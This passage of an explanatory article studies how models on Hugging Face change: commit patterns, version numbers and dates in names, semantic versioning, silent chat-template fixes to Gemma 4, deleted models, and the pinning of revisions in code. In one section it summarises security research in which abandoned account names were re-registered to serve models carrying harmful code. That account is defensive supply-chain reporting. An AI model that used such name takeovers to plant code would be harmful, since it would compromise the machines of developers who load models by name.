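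A program finds the arrows by trial and error. It adds, removes or reverses an arrow, and keeps the change if the network's score improves. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity, so an arrow has to improve the fit enough to justify itself. The team then made a version with two copies of each variable, one for the previous commit and one for the current commit. From this they could calculate

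P(type of this commit | type of the previous commit)

which is the probability of each type once the previous one is known. For example, imagine 1,000 pairs of consecutive commits. In 200 pairs, the earlier commit changes the documentation, and in 120 of those the later one does too. The probability that documentation follows documentation is then 120/200, or 60%. If only 20% of all commits change documentation, knowing the previous commit has tripled the estimate.

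The draft's clearest result is that commits tend to repeat the type of the commit before them. This was especially true of external documentation, output data, sharing, training infrastructure and validation infrastructure. For example, someone who edits a model card often edits it again a few minutes later. Pre-processing commits rarely followed one another, but 67% of them also changed the model's structure, probably because developers upload the tokenizer and configuration together. Of the commits made more than a week after the previous one, 40% changed the external documentation.

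This analysis covered 10,000 models with at least ten commits each. Most models on the hub have fewer than five, so the results describe an unusually active minority. Scripts are probably overrepresented in this group. A script that uploads 80 checkpoints would produce 79 pairs in which one training infrastructure commit follows another.

The network's arrows also don't show causes, although the draft describes the method as revealing causal relationships. If documentation often follows new weights, the new weights may have made the old card wrong, or the developer may have planned both changes from the start, and the network would look the same either way.

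Both versions of the study conclude that commits follow CRISP-DM, a standard description of data-mining projects whose stages are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. The draft assigns project metadata commits to the first stage. But if most of those commits are the hub's own first commits, they show that somebody created a repository and give little evidence of anyone's understanding of a business. It is easier to accept the broader point that developers often return to earlier work, though that would be true of almost any project.

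### Popularity and collaboration

The draft of *How do Machine Learning Models Change* counted models in the top 5% as popular. These models had more of their training infrastructure commits in the first phase, and the team advised developers who want a successful model to invest early in infrastructure. The revised abstract no longer makes this claim and reports instead that popular models start out more mature. The draft's advice was doubtful anyway, because famous laboratories attract users for reasons unrelated to the order of their commits.

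The draft's results on collaboration differ by sample. In the random sample of 50,000 models, closer collaboration was associated with more training infrastructure commits. In the sample of more active models, it was associated with fewer of them and more documentation. The measure of collaboration may explain part of this difference, because it combines the number of contributors with how often they commit. One person whose script commits often can therefore appear highly collaborative, particularly in a sample where most models have very few commits. The result for the more active models also makes more practical sense, since several people working on one model have more need for documentation. The revised abstract says only that collaborative projects show "unique documentation and technical evolution patterns".

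### Does a quiet repository mean neglect?

Castaño and colleagues link the large low-maintenance group to the problem of poor documentation on the hub, and it is tempting to go further and call those models neglected. The argument would run as follows:

1. A model that people use needs changes after its release.
2. Whoever makes those changes leaves commits in the model's repository.
3. This model has had few commits, or none for a long time.
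4. Therefore nobody is looking after it.

The usual reply to premise 1 is that weights do not wear out. A model that sorted photographs of birds correctly in 2022 will give the same answers to the same photographs today if the software around it works the same way. A researcher repeating an old experiment, or a company that has spent months testing a model, may prefer that the owner leave the files alone.

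Some models go out of date faster than others. A model that identifies birds can stay accurate for longer than one that detects spam, because spam changes faster, and a model that answers questions about tax law can be wrong within a year. The software around every model also changes, so even a finished model may need a small repair when a library is updated. The thesis *Characterizing the changes in the evolution of deep learning models* found that the design of software libraries and their default settings can affect how models change.

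Premise 2 is weaker still. If a library update breaks a model, the library's developers may fix the problem in their own code without any change to the model's repository. The model's developers may also do most of their work on GitHub. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* covers 16,200 commits from Hugging Face and 141,200 from the related GitHub repositories, besides those it labelled by hand. Some of the GitHub commits will have concerned other software, but there were nearly nine times as many of them, so a study of the hub alone can miss a lot of activity. Developers can also answer questions for years without making a commit.

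Even premise 3, which is easy to check, provides little evidence of neglect when most repositories are quiet. In the October 2023 HFCommunity data, about 86% of the older repositories were quiet. If 30% of the older repositories were neglected, and all of those were quiet, then 30/86, or about 35%, of the quiet ones would be neglected. Learning that a repository is quiet would therefore raise the estimated chance of neglect by at most five percentage points. Quietness is stronger evidence in a group where it is unusual. If only 40% of heavily used chat models were quiet, and 30% were neglected, up to 75% of the quiet ones would be neglected.

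Neglect requires both a need for change and the lack of a response, and commits show only part of the response. Other evidence can help to tell a finished model from a neglected one:

| Evidence | Finished model | Neglected model |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | few, or the owner replies | several users confirm a fault and the owner never replies |
| Current software | the model loads and gives the expected output | it fails, or works only with an old library |
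| Proposed fixes | the owner accepts them or explains why not | they stay open for months |
| Model card | says that the weights are final | gives instructions that no longer work |

An owner may also have chosen to stop work because a newer model replaced the old one. If the owner states this on the model card and links to the newer model, users know why work stopped, but those who keep using the old model still shouldn't expect repairs.

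Unanswered bug reports are probably the best sign of neglect, because they show that a user needed something and didn't get it. Collecting them takes some work because, without an issue tracker, they are mixed in with questions, thanks and proposed changes. The closed discussions in the 2023 grading are only a rough substitute, since an owner can close a report without fixing anything, or fix the fault and leave the report open. A better measure would cover only models with at least one credible bug report, and count how many of those reports received a useful reply or a fix within, say, 60 days. This would exclude most models on the hub, because models that nobody uses get no bug reports, but neglect of those models matters much less.

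## Releases, version numbers and model names

Most users of a model never look at its commits. They choose a release, which is a state of the model that its developer presents as a version. A release may contain one commit or several hundred. Developers on Hugging Face mark releases with a Git tag, a number in the model's name, a date in the name, or a new repository, and they can combine these methods. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a number and a date in its name and its own repository.

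### Tags

Ordinary software projects usually mark releases with tags. All versions stay in one repository, so a user can load v1.0 by name and list every commit between v1.0 and v2.0. Owners can move or delete tags, but the bigger problem is that hardly anyone on the hub uses them.

The 2024 draft of *How do Machine Learning Models Change* found release tags on just over 550 of about 380,000 models in November 2023, or about one in 700. Some of these tags marked training checkpoints, with names such as `global_step200`. After removing them, the team counted about 130 models with at least five releases. This count left out models with only two or three proper versions, so between about 130 and 550 models used tags for real releases.

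Most models had little to tag, since the median model had three commits. Hugging Face also does little to encourage tagging. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* covers demos, carbon emissions and social media posts, but has no step for tagging the released commit. The draft's example of a well-tagged repository, with tags such as 4.2.2 and 4.3.0, is Stanford's CoreNLP, a software package that had version numbers long before the hub existed.

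The revised version of *How do Machine Learning Models Change* covers 2,251 releases from 202 models, about 11 per model. It finds that releases contain larger updates than single commits, especially to model outputs, sharing and documentation. The breakdown was different in the earlier draft, which covered about 1,200 releases from 127 models and labelled 1,044 releases as external documentation, 274 as model structure and none as output data.

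That zero is hard to believe, because the team's scheme for classifying commits counts a new weight file as output data, and the draft also reports that weights were the main thing that changed between releases. The team downloaded 173 releases of 27 models and compared the name, dimensions, number format and average value of each block of weights. The names and dimensions mostly stayed the same while the values changed, so at least in this small sample, a new tagged release usually meant more training of the same design. The revised version's emphasis on model outputs fits this result much better than the zero does.

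With so few models, one user can also change the totals. The draft shows a jump in project metadata releases in mid-2023, which the team traced to a single account, `monai-test`.

### Numbers in names

A version number in a model's name is more visible than a tag because it appears in search results, in users' code and in any paper that cites the model. But the owner can choose any number, and it doesn't change when the files do. If the developer of `heron-7b` corrected the tokenizer in the `heron-7b-v2` repository, the repository's name would stay the same.

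*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* is the largest study of these names. The team collected 196,211 language models on 17 March 2024 and kept the 52,227 that had at least a million weights and whose base model a script could identify. They left out 1,497 models that, like Llama 2 and Gemma, required the owner's permission to access, so the results describe ordinary uploads better than the flagship models of large companies.

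The study is best known for identifying 148 naming practices among 384 model names, each from a different owner. The team split the names at hyphens and slashes and sorted the parts into 12 types, such as size, language, task and version. Each distinct combination of types counts as one naming practice. For example, `AskPaul-V2` combines an identifier (a name the owner made up) with a version, while `Qwen-7b` combines a base model with a size. Two researchers labelled the names separately, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.74, and then resolved their disagreements.

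The most common naming practice was to use an identifier alone, which accounted for 18% of names. Of the 148 practices, 128 appeared in only one or two names, so a larger sample would almost certainly have produced more. The count is mainly evidence that the hub has no naming standard.

To count version numbers, the team searched all 52,227 names for a "v" followed by a number. They found 3,471 such names, or 6.6%. About two thirds of these had a whole number, such as v2, and the rest had a decimal, such as v1.1. The search missed `ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1`, which has a number but no "v". It also counted some numbers that belong to another model. In `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-4-bit`, for example, v0.2 is the version of Mistral's original model and doesn't show how often the maker of the compressed copy has updated it.

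Models whose names gave a size but no base model averaged 1,163 downloads, while those whose names gave a base model but no size averaged 102. The team suggests that users want clear names. A more likely explanation is that well-known laboratories often publish original models in several sizes and put the size in the name. Adding a size to a hobbyist's model name would therefore probably not increase downloads by as much as these averages imply.

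How much a model changes from one version number to the next also varies. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, according to 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a third-party guide to running it. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Someone who expected a small update from 4 to 4.1 could find that the new model doesn't fit on their machine.

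### How many weight changes have no version number?

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* states in its abstract that 40.87% of changes to weight files are reflected in neither the version numbers in names nor the documentation. In its results section, however, 40.87% is the share of all file changes that affected weight files (524,419 of 1,282,874).

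There were 151 weight changes for every version number in a model name, so by the team's measure more than 99% of weight changes were unmarked. The comparison doesn't include documentation.

But 99% is too high, and automatic checkpoints are only part of the reason. The team reports an average of 12 weight changes per model that had any. Dividing 524,419 by 12 gives about 43,700 models, or 84% of the sample. That many models are very unlikely to have had their weights replaced after publication, so the count almost certainly includes first uploads. A single upload could also add 15 changes if the model's weights are split into 15 files.

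A better estimate would come from counting only commits that replaced existing weights, and checking the name, model card and tags for any sign of the change. Nobody seems to have published one. Still, the study shows that weights changed far more often than names did.

### Dates in names

Developers who use dates instead of version numbers don't have to decide whether an update is big enough for v2. Anyone can see which of two dated models is newer, and a date doesn't imply compatibility that the developer might fail to maintain.

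The dates in DeepSeek's recent model names don't show whether a release is a minor update or an official version replacing a preview. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a setup guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, describes the release named 1017 as a minor update from 17 October 2026. Only the weights differ from the launch release of 9 September; the configuration, tokenizer and prompt format are the same. Crusoe's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a copy of an earlier

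model with DeepSeek's description, calls that model the official release that replaces a preview.

It is debatable whether the October update was "minor". DeepSeek reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. The update got no new version number, while the change from 4 to 4.1 came with a near doubling in size.

These dates also have no year, so a release from January 2027 might be called 0115, which sorts before 1017. The date may also differ from the upload date. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* gives 30 July as the model's release date on Hugging Face. Time zones could explain the difference, but a researcher who needs the exact day should check the commit.

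Model names without dates can also mislead users. `DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash` still refers to the September launch release, but a new user could easily assume it is the current version. vLLM recommends the October weights by default and labels the launch release "0909", a date that isn't in the release's official name.

### New repositories

Putting each release in its own repository protects users from unexpected changes like the June update in the heron-7b example. Hugging Face recommends separate repositories for different weights because each model then has its own web address and download count and is easier to find. Developers can group the repositories into a collection.

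Publishing each version in its own repository divides the model's history. Git can't show which commits lie between two versions, and discussions about a fault in v1 don't appear on the page for v2. Unless the owner adds a `new_version` link, users also have to find the other versions themselves, which is often difficult.

The 52,227-model study checked a random sample of 330 models with whole-number versions for an earlier or later version by the same owner, and found none for 57% of them. In a sample of 288 models with decimal versions, it found none for 65%. The study suggests that owners may have removed some of the missing versions, but others may never have been published. One of its examples is `vicuna-33b-v1.3`. Its developer, LMSYS, also published smaller Vicuna models as v1.3, so the number probably belonged to the whole family, and there may never have been a 33-billion-weight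 v1.2. Other developers keep v1 private, or copy the number from the base model.

### Do bigger numbers mean bigger changes?

For the models that did have a neighbouring version, the team compared the two repositories:

| What differed between the two versions | Whole numbers (v1 to v2) | Decimals (v1.1 to v1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weight files | 67% | 48% |
| README file | 68% | 75% |
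| Model card text | 71% | 80% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, so whole-number versions were somewhat more likely to mark a substantial change, as a software developer would expect.

The second row has a serious weakness because the team compared the sizes of weight files, not their hashes. Further training changes the weights but normally leaves the file size the same. If heron-7b's developer retrained the model for three months and published the result as v2, this method would find no change in the weights. The 27 tagged models in the draft of *How do Machine Learning Models Change* suggest that this is the most common kind of update. The true shares are probably higher than 67% and 48%, and nobody knows whether the gap between them would remain.

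The team then read the documentation to find out what had changed, but only for pairs with different file sizes, 71 with whole version numbers and 40 with decimals. They found 28 types of change in the first group, including the number of training rounds, the dataset and the licence, and eight in the second. The first group was larger, so it also had more chances to include rare types. The study's introduction gives these figures as 31 and 10 and calls them averages per version, but the results show that they are totals for each group. The percentages in the results correspond to roughly 160 recorded changes across the 111 pairs, or about one and a half per pair.

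The team sorted the types into nine categories and compared whole-number with decimal versions using Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The two groups differed significantly in configuration changes, licence changes and a mixed category that included language and task, but not in the other six categories, which included datasets, performance and model architecture.

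The team suggests from this that developers often choose version numbers arbitrarily. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. A test on only 40 decimal pairs could easily miss a real difference. The architecture result is also odd, since the team found architecture changes only in whole-number versions, and the larger comparison showed a significant difference in base models.

The documentation is also unreliable. The model cards of Superswallow-70b v0.2 and v0.3 differed only in the model's name, although the weight files had changed. A user deciding whether to move to v0.3 could not tell from the version number or the card how the two models differed.

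### What is a breaking change for a model?

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* recommends that the hub move towards semantic versioning, a rule from ordinary software that gives each release three numbers, major.minor.patch. If a program is at version 1.4.2, a fix that doesn't disturb existing code makes the next version 1.4.3. A new feature that old code can ignore makes it 1.5.0. A breaking change, which can stop existing code from working, makes it 2.0.0.

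The rule lets users automate updates. A project can set its installation software to accept any later 1.x version but wait for a person's approval before installing 2.0.0. This works only if the developer has declared an interface, meaning the functions, inputs and outputs that users may rely on. An update is breaking if it violates that declaration.

Retrained weights are the hardest case for this rule. If version 1 of a model passes 800 of 1,000 test prompts and version 2 passes 850, version 2 may have fixed 110 failures and introduced 60 new ones. A product that depends on some of those 60 prompts would break, even though the model improved on average. The same two totals are consistent with any number of new failures from 0 to 150.

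The published scores for DeepSeek's October update are even less informative. The old weights scored 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the new ones scored 42.3. If each score is the percentage of tasks solved, the new model could have failed every task the old one solved and still scored 42.3. This is extremely unlikely, but ruling it out requires results for each task. The new model also gives shorter outputs, which saves most users money but could be a problem for those who need detailed reports. Nobody can promise that retraining preserves every useful answer, so the safest choice is a new major version.

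Even a simple correction to a chat template can cause problems for users who have worked around the fault. Suppose the template for heron-7b left out a marker that should come before each answer, and the developer adds it. Most users get better answers, but a user who had already added the marker in their own code now sends it twice and may get worse results. Software has the same problem, because someone may come to depend on any fault that lasts long enough. A patch number is still reasonable if the model card had always described the correct format, because the user's code relied on something the developer never promised. If the correction also changes the format of the model's requests to outside tools, programs that read those requests can fail, so the update should get a major version number.

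A compressed copy doesn't fit into the version sequence because it exists alongside the original and doesn't replace it. Calling it v1.1 would wrongly suggest that users of v1.0 should move to it. It needs the original's version number plus a label for the compression, such as "1.0, 4-bit". If its maker releases a corrected 4-bit copy of the same original, that copy needs an additional number. Hugging Face advises developers to put compressed copies in separate repositories, link them to the original and document any difference in performance.

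A model's licence can change while every file that affects its output stays the same, so semantic versioning would treat the change as trivial. But if the new terms forbid commercial use, a company may have to stop using later versions. A licence change should at least get a new version number and a clear notice. Otherwise, a company that accepts updates automatically could receive a model under terms it has not reviewed.

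These cases raise three separate questions, and a single number can't answer all of them:

| Change | Does existing code still run? | Can answers change? | Do the legal terms change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | usually | yes | no |
| Corrected chat template | usually | yes | no |
| Compressed copy | only with suitable software | yes | usually not |
| New licence | yes | no | yes |

### Proposals and an objection

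The 52,227-model study proposes moving version information from model names to a fixed place, such as the model card's metadata or the configuration file. Major version numbers would mark substantial changes that may require users to adjust their systems, and minor numbers would mark compatible improvements. The study also suggests building on labels that developers already use for derived models, such as "4bit" and "distilled", though only about 13% of the names it examined contained such a label.

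Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, want model hubs to standardise version numbers and provide tools for checking new versions. Some developers who publish models go further and want the hub to enforce version numbers.

A hub could enforce version-numbering rules for the parts of a model that software can compare. It could reject a patch number if the vocabulary or the dimensions of the network have changed, or require a new number whenever a weight file's hash changes. Inspecting the files wouldn't show whether the model still answers a tax question correctly with the new weights.

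The main objection to semantic versioning for models is that a model has no declared interface for an update to break. A software developer writes down what a function should do, so anyone can check whether a new version still does it. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text, and it learns its behaviour from data, not from a specification of the right answer to each prompt. If every change to the weights is potentially breaking, every retrained model gets a new major number, and the number only counts releases. If developers give a retrained model a minor number instead, they are guessing that the update breaks nothing.

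The objection is right about open-ended behaviour, but models also have parts with a fixed interface, such as the prompt format, the maximum input length and the format of requests to outside tools. For some models, even an update that changes only the weights breaks something specific, which makes it clearly major. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find texts with similar lists. If a library has stored lists for a million documents and the developer retrains the model, new lists are no longer comparable with the stored ones, and the library has to process every document again. Adapters have a similar problem because they are trained for particular weights. They may load on the new weights without an error but work badly.

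Developers could also make a limited promise about behaviour by publishing a set of prompts that every minor version must pass. If a new version passes all 300 prompts that the old one passed, and those prompts are a random sample of a user's work, the share of previously good answers that are now bad is probably below 1%. (If the true share were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But a developer's test prompts may not be such a sample, because they may have little in common with prompts from a hospital or a bank, and the developer may train on them. If a model's answers vary randomly, developers also need to run each prompt several times, because a single failure can be due to chance.

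How much users would gain also depends on how they update. Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied 323 open-source projects on GitHub that use downloadable models. The projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (14%). They changed their software libraries about three times as often. They usually added new models and kept the old ones, and some added a model solely to test the one they already had. The study compared the models used in successive releases of each project's code, so it would probably miss new weights published under an unchanged name.

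Developers who treat each new model as a separate choice have little use for version numbers that let software update automatically. They would benefit more from a name that always refers to the same files and a short account of what changed and which test scores got worse. The model's publisher can already provide both with a tag or a new repository and a few lines in the model card.

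## Models that change or disappear under the same name

The owner of a model on a hub can change its files without changing its name. Someone who returns to the model after six months may find that the files have changed, that the model behaves differently, or that it can no longer be downloaded. Pinning to a commit identifier ensures that the files are the same and helps keep the model's behaviour consistent, but it doesn't help if the repository is gone.

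| What happens | User who loads by name | User who pinned a commit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes a file | gets the new file | gets the old file |
| The software that runs the model changes | output may change | output may change |
| The owner deletes the repository | download fails | download fails |
| Somebody else takes over the name | gets the new owner's files | download fails |

When a download fails, a copy on the user's own machine still works. (The first row assumes that the owner has not squashed the history.)

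A model's output can change even when its files are identical. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) mentions compression, hardware and software versions as causes. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, and two chips may add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This changes the scores only slightly, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

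The download route can change how a model behaves, even when its weights stay the same. The forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* gives one user's account of this. The user was investigating why many models behaved oddly on the user's own computer, including a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 4. The model's page on Hugging Face showed a long chat template, but the user had downloaded it through the hub's connection to Ollama, which supplied a template of only a few lines. The short template had places for a system instruction, a prompt and a response, but none for tools.

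### New chat templates for Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. By about mid-August, the repository for the 31-billion-weight chat version had 13 commits, according to Google's *gemma-4-31B-it*. The two weight files, which make up nearly all of the repository's 62.6 GB, had not changed since the release commit, and neither had the main configuration file or the default text-generation settings. But Google had changed the chat template, an 18.7 kB file, in July.

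The proposal for that change on Hugging Face lists what it corrected. Several of the faults affected tool calls, in which the model asks another program to do something, such as look up an order:

- The old template wrote an empty value as `None`, which is Python's word for it. The new one writes `null`, as most data formats do.
- The new template by default keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation during a chain of tool calls.
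- Two consecutive messages from the model could leave the markers around its turn unbalanced.
- If a program supplied the details of a tool call as plain text, the old template silently produced a malformed request. The new one stops with an error.

The last correction could break existing programs that supplied the details as plain text and worked well enough with the malformed requests.

Google also published new test scores, reproduced in The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. On Tau2, a test of simulated customer service, the 31B model gained 10.1 points on telecommunications tasks, to 62.7%, and two to three points on retail and airline tasks. On BFCL, a test of tool calls, it gained only 0.4 points. The weights stayed the same, so the gains didn't come from further training. The new template probably explains much of them, but the scores are for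 the whole update, so they don't separate the template's effect from that of other settings or software. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different telecommunications scores for "Gemma 4 31B", one 52.6% and the other 62.7%.

Google announced the changes and described the template fix in the commit message, so "stealth update" is a little unfair. Users objected mainly to the unchanged name, and some wanted "Gemma 4.1". Their complaint seems reasonable, because a program that loaded the model by name received the new template without any signal, and its developer may not follow Google's announcements. The old version was easy to recover, however, because the April template was still in the repository's history.

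July's correction followed earlier ones in the Gemma 4 family. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a security company, keeps a copy of another Gemma 4 model's commit log, which lists template fixes on 28 April, 18 May and 12 July. A commit on 10 April also corrected tool calls and may have changed the template. Counting the original, users of that model received at least four templates in under four months.

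Before Google released its July fix, one user was already sharing a corrected template. In the discussion of the fix, that user linked to the template and said that Google's list matched the problems they had noted. Another user, who was running this homemade template, asked whether it or Google's was better. A pin alone would not let someone repeat the second user's results, because that system combined Google's weights with a template from somewhere else.

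Developers have corrected templates after release before. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, Rocketknight1 changed another model's template "to match the blog post". Users of the supplied template had been using the wrong format until then, though anyone who had written it by hand from the blog post would already have had the right one. In a different repository, fndzompos asked about a commit that had deleted the template, in *Why was the chat template removed from the tokenizer_config?*. A second user complained that the standard function for formatting conversations no longer worked unless they supplied a template, although they could get the old one from an earlier commit. A faulty template is harder to notice than a missing one, because it can make answers slightly worse for months without causing an error.

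Nobody seems to know how often developers make such changes without telling users. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* reports that 40.87% of file changes affected weights, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them were unannounced.

### Models that disappear

The owner of a repository can delete it or make it private at any time. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, anyone else who visits a private repository gets the error "404 - Repo not found" and cannot copy it. Users can't tell from this message whether the owner has hidden the model temporarily or removed it permanently.

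Even a small risk for each model adds up in research that uses many. If each model had a 0.2% chance of becoming unreachable within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 50 models tested in a paper would become unreachable in that time would be a little under 10%. In practice the losses would not be independent, since an owner who leaves the hub may remove several models at once.

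Deleting a repository does not delete the copies that other people have made. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, as the news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models were usually named after female celebrities or internet personalities on Civitai, but the copies on Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors could not tell what they were for.

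In this case the name changed but the contents stayed the same. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models with the SHA-256 hash of each file. Such a list can identify exact copies under any name, but not copies converted to another format.

Surviving copies seriously harm the people whose likenesses these models imitate, but researchers also depend on such copies when they need a withdrawn model for an ordinary reason, such as repeating an experiment. They then have to decide whether to trust a stranger's upload. A matching hash would show that the upload is identical to the original, but the original hash may have disappeared with the repository. Recording the hashes of important files while the model is still online makes this check possible later.

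### When someone else takes over an account name

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `example-lab/heron-7b`. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a different model as `heron-7b`, and every program that loads the model by name will download it. The new weights may be bad, but a bigger danger is that the repository may contain code that runs on the user's machine.

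Users usually get some warning if the original owner deletes a model, because their programs stop working until someone re-creates the name. They may get none if the owner first moved the model to another account. Suppose a larger company buys `example-lab`, transfers `heron-7b` to its own account and deletes the old account. Ana's script keeps working because the hub redirects requests to the new name. If a stranger then registers `example-lab` and uploads another `heron-7b`, the redirect ends and Ana's script downloads the stranger's model, with no error to alert her.

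Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks, tested the danger on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded replacement models containing harmful code and gained access to the environments in which the services ran them. Google's environment was isolated, with limited access to anything else. The researchers later removed the harmful code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that anyone could register.

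Hugging Face had known about the problem for about two years. In *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, Legit Security, another security firm, describes reporting it in 2023. Hugging Face replied that it already retired popular names, and The Information reported that this happened automatically when developers renamed their most popular models and datasets. Yet Legit Security was able to register `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the `ai-forever` account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face then blocked that name manually.

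The 2025 tests show that retiring popular names still left gaps. In response to Saraf and Balassiano's report, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared and preventing customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. That protects Google's customers but not people who download directly from the hub. A simple remedy would be for the hub never to reissue the name of an account that has published a model. Some people would have to choose a different name, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

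Hugging Face advises users to pin a revision. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that a pin ensures that only the trusted version loads, even if someone else takes over the name. If that happens, the download fails because the new owner's repository doesn't contain the old commit. This is far better than running a stranger's code, but the user needs a saved copy to keep using the model.

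The pin has to be a commit identifier, because a new owner can also create a `main` branch or a `v1.0` tag. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a function, `list_repo_refs()`, that shows the commit that each branch and tag points to. A user who wants v1.0 can look up its commit identifier once and pin that.

### How often does software pin its models?

In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) looked for unpinned models in 200 open-source projects. "No Model Version Pinning" is one of the study's five code smells, which are programming habits that are not themselves errors but tend to cause trouble later. The definition covers models from hubs, models run through programs such as Ollama, and models that companies serve online.

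The team took 100 projects from an earlier study and collected another 100 from GitHub, choosing recently updated Python projects with more than 20 stars. Their program read the source code without running it and flagged each call that matched a rule. It found unpinned models in 72 of the 200 projects (36%) and flagged 2,472 calls, or about 34 per affected project. Developers who use an unpinned model name evidently tend to repeat it throughout their code. The team checked 23 of the flagged calls by hand, and 22 had been flagged correctly.

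The share of hub users who pin their models could be lower than the overall 36%. The team searched GitHub for "openai", among other terms, so many of the projects probably call only online services. Pinning is also easier with those services. The study's example of a pinned model is a name ending in a date, while a hub user has to find and copy a 40-character code.

The other 64% of projects did not necessarily pin anything. The team did not measure how many unpinned calls the program missed. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of the program in a larger follow-up, *LLM Code Smells*, using 381 files that people had checked by hand. About 91% of its alerts were correct, and it found about 72% of the smells in those files. If the first version missed a similar share, 36% is too low, but perhaps not by much, because the program overlooks a project only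 if it misses every unpinned call in it.

The follow-up checked 692 projects for nine smells and found at least one in 73.5% of them. Several of the smells, such as failing to set a limit on the length of answers, are unrelated to versions, so this figure is not the share of projects with unpinned models.

In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that rely on models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection, for their main functions. They report "limited version control" and found that developers scatter model names across source code, configuration files and README pages. Only 21.2% of the projects documented their models outside the code. More than half used several models, each of which needs its own pin.

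Even a single model may need to be pinned in two places. An example in the study loads a language model's tokenizer and weights by name in separate commands, which is the usual method in Hugging Face's library. If a developer adds a revision to only one command, the files loaded by the other can still change. If Ben had pinned only the weights of heron-7b, he would by luck have got the best combination, the first weights and the corrected tokenizer. With a model whose developer later changed the vocabulary, the same mistake could produce nonsense.

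Leaving a model unpinned is sometimes reasonable, because a pin also keeps out fixes. Gemma 4 users who pinned the April revision kept its faulty template until they changed the pin. For a hobby project, the newest files are often the better choice. Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend pinning a version and treating each update as a deliberate change. That makes sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, but only if somebody checks for updates.

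### Stable results from open models

When researchers test a model and publish their conclusions, readers assume that a model with the same label will behave the same way later. Michaelov and colleagues call the failure of this assumption the versioning problem. They argue that models available only through a company's servers are unsuitable for many studies, partly because the company can change or retire them.

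They argue for open models because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can keep running a known version, whatever its developer does next. They conclude that open weights are sufficient for testing a model and for comparing it with others. However, open weights "enable stable versioning, but do not guarantee it", because the developer can still update the model or take it down. They advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded a model and, if possible, to keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows. They also advise researchers to report their hardware and software and publish their code.

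A download date is a weak way to identify a model, since the files may have come from an old cached copy. A commit identifier avoids this problem and takes hardly any more space in a paper. Adding the hashes of the weight files helps if the owner later squashes the commit history, since readers can then recognise the right weights in any copy they find. Researchers who supply their own chat template or settings need to publish those too.

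An important broad claim about language models should hold for other models too, so losing the revision it was first tested on often matters little. But if researchers try to repeat the result with another model and fail, they need the original files to find out whether the first result was wrong or the two models really differ. They also need the original files to check claims about one particular model, for example that it is safe enough for a hospital to use.

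How much a lost model matters also depends on what the researchers claimed. Michaelov and colleagues accept even closed models for an existence proof, which shows only that some model can do something. If a model proved a theorem, for example, anyone can still check the proof after the model is gone. A claim that one model scores three points higher than another is much harder to check if either model has changed.

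Small models are easier to keep copies of. A model with a billion weights takes up about 2 GB, compared with 62.6 GB for the Gemma 4 repository. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise social scientists to start with small, open models because their main concern is that other researchers should be able to repeat a finding. They also note that companies own the main hubs, and suggest Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, as a possible non-profit alternative. Academics already use Zenodo for data and code, so a research team could store a small model there with the rest of its material if the licence permits it.

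## What model cards say and how they are kept up

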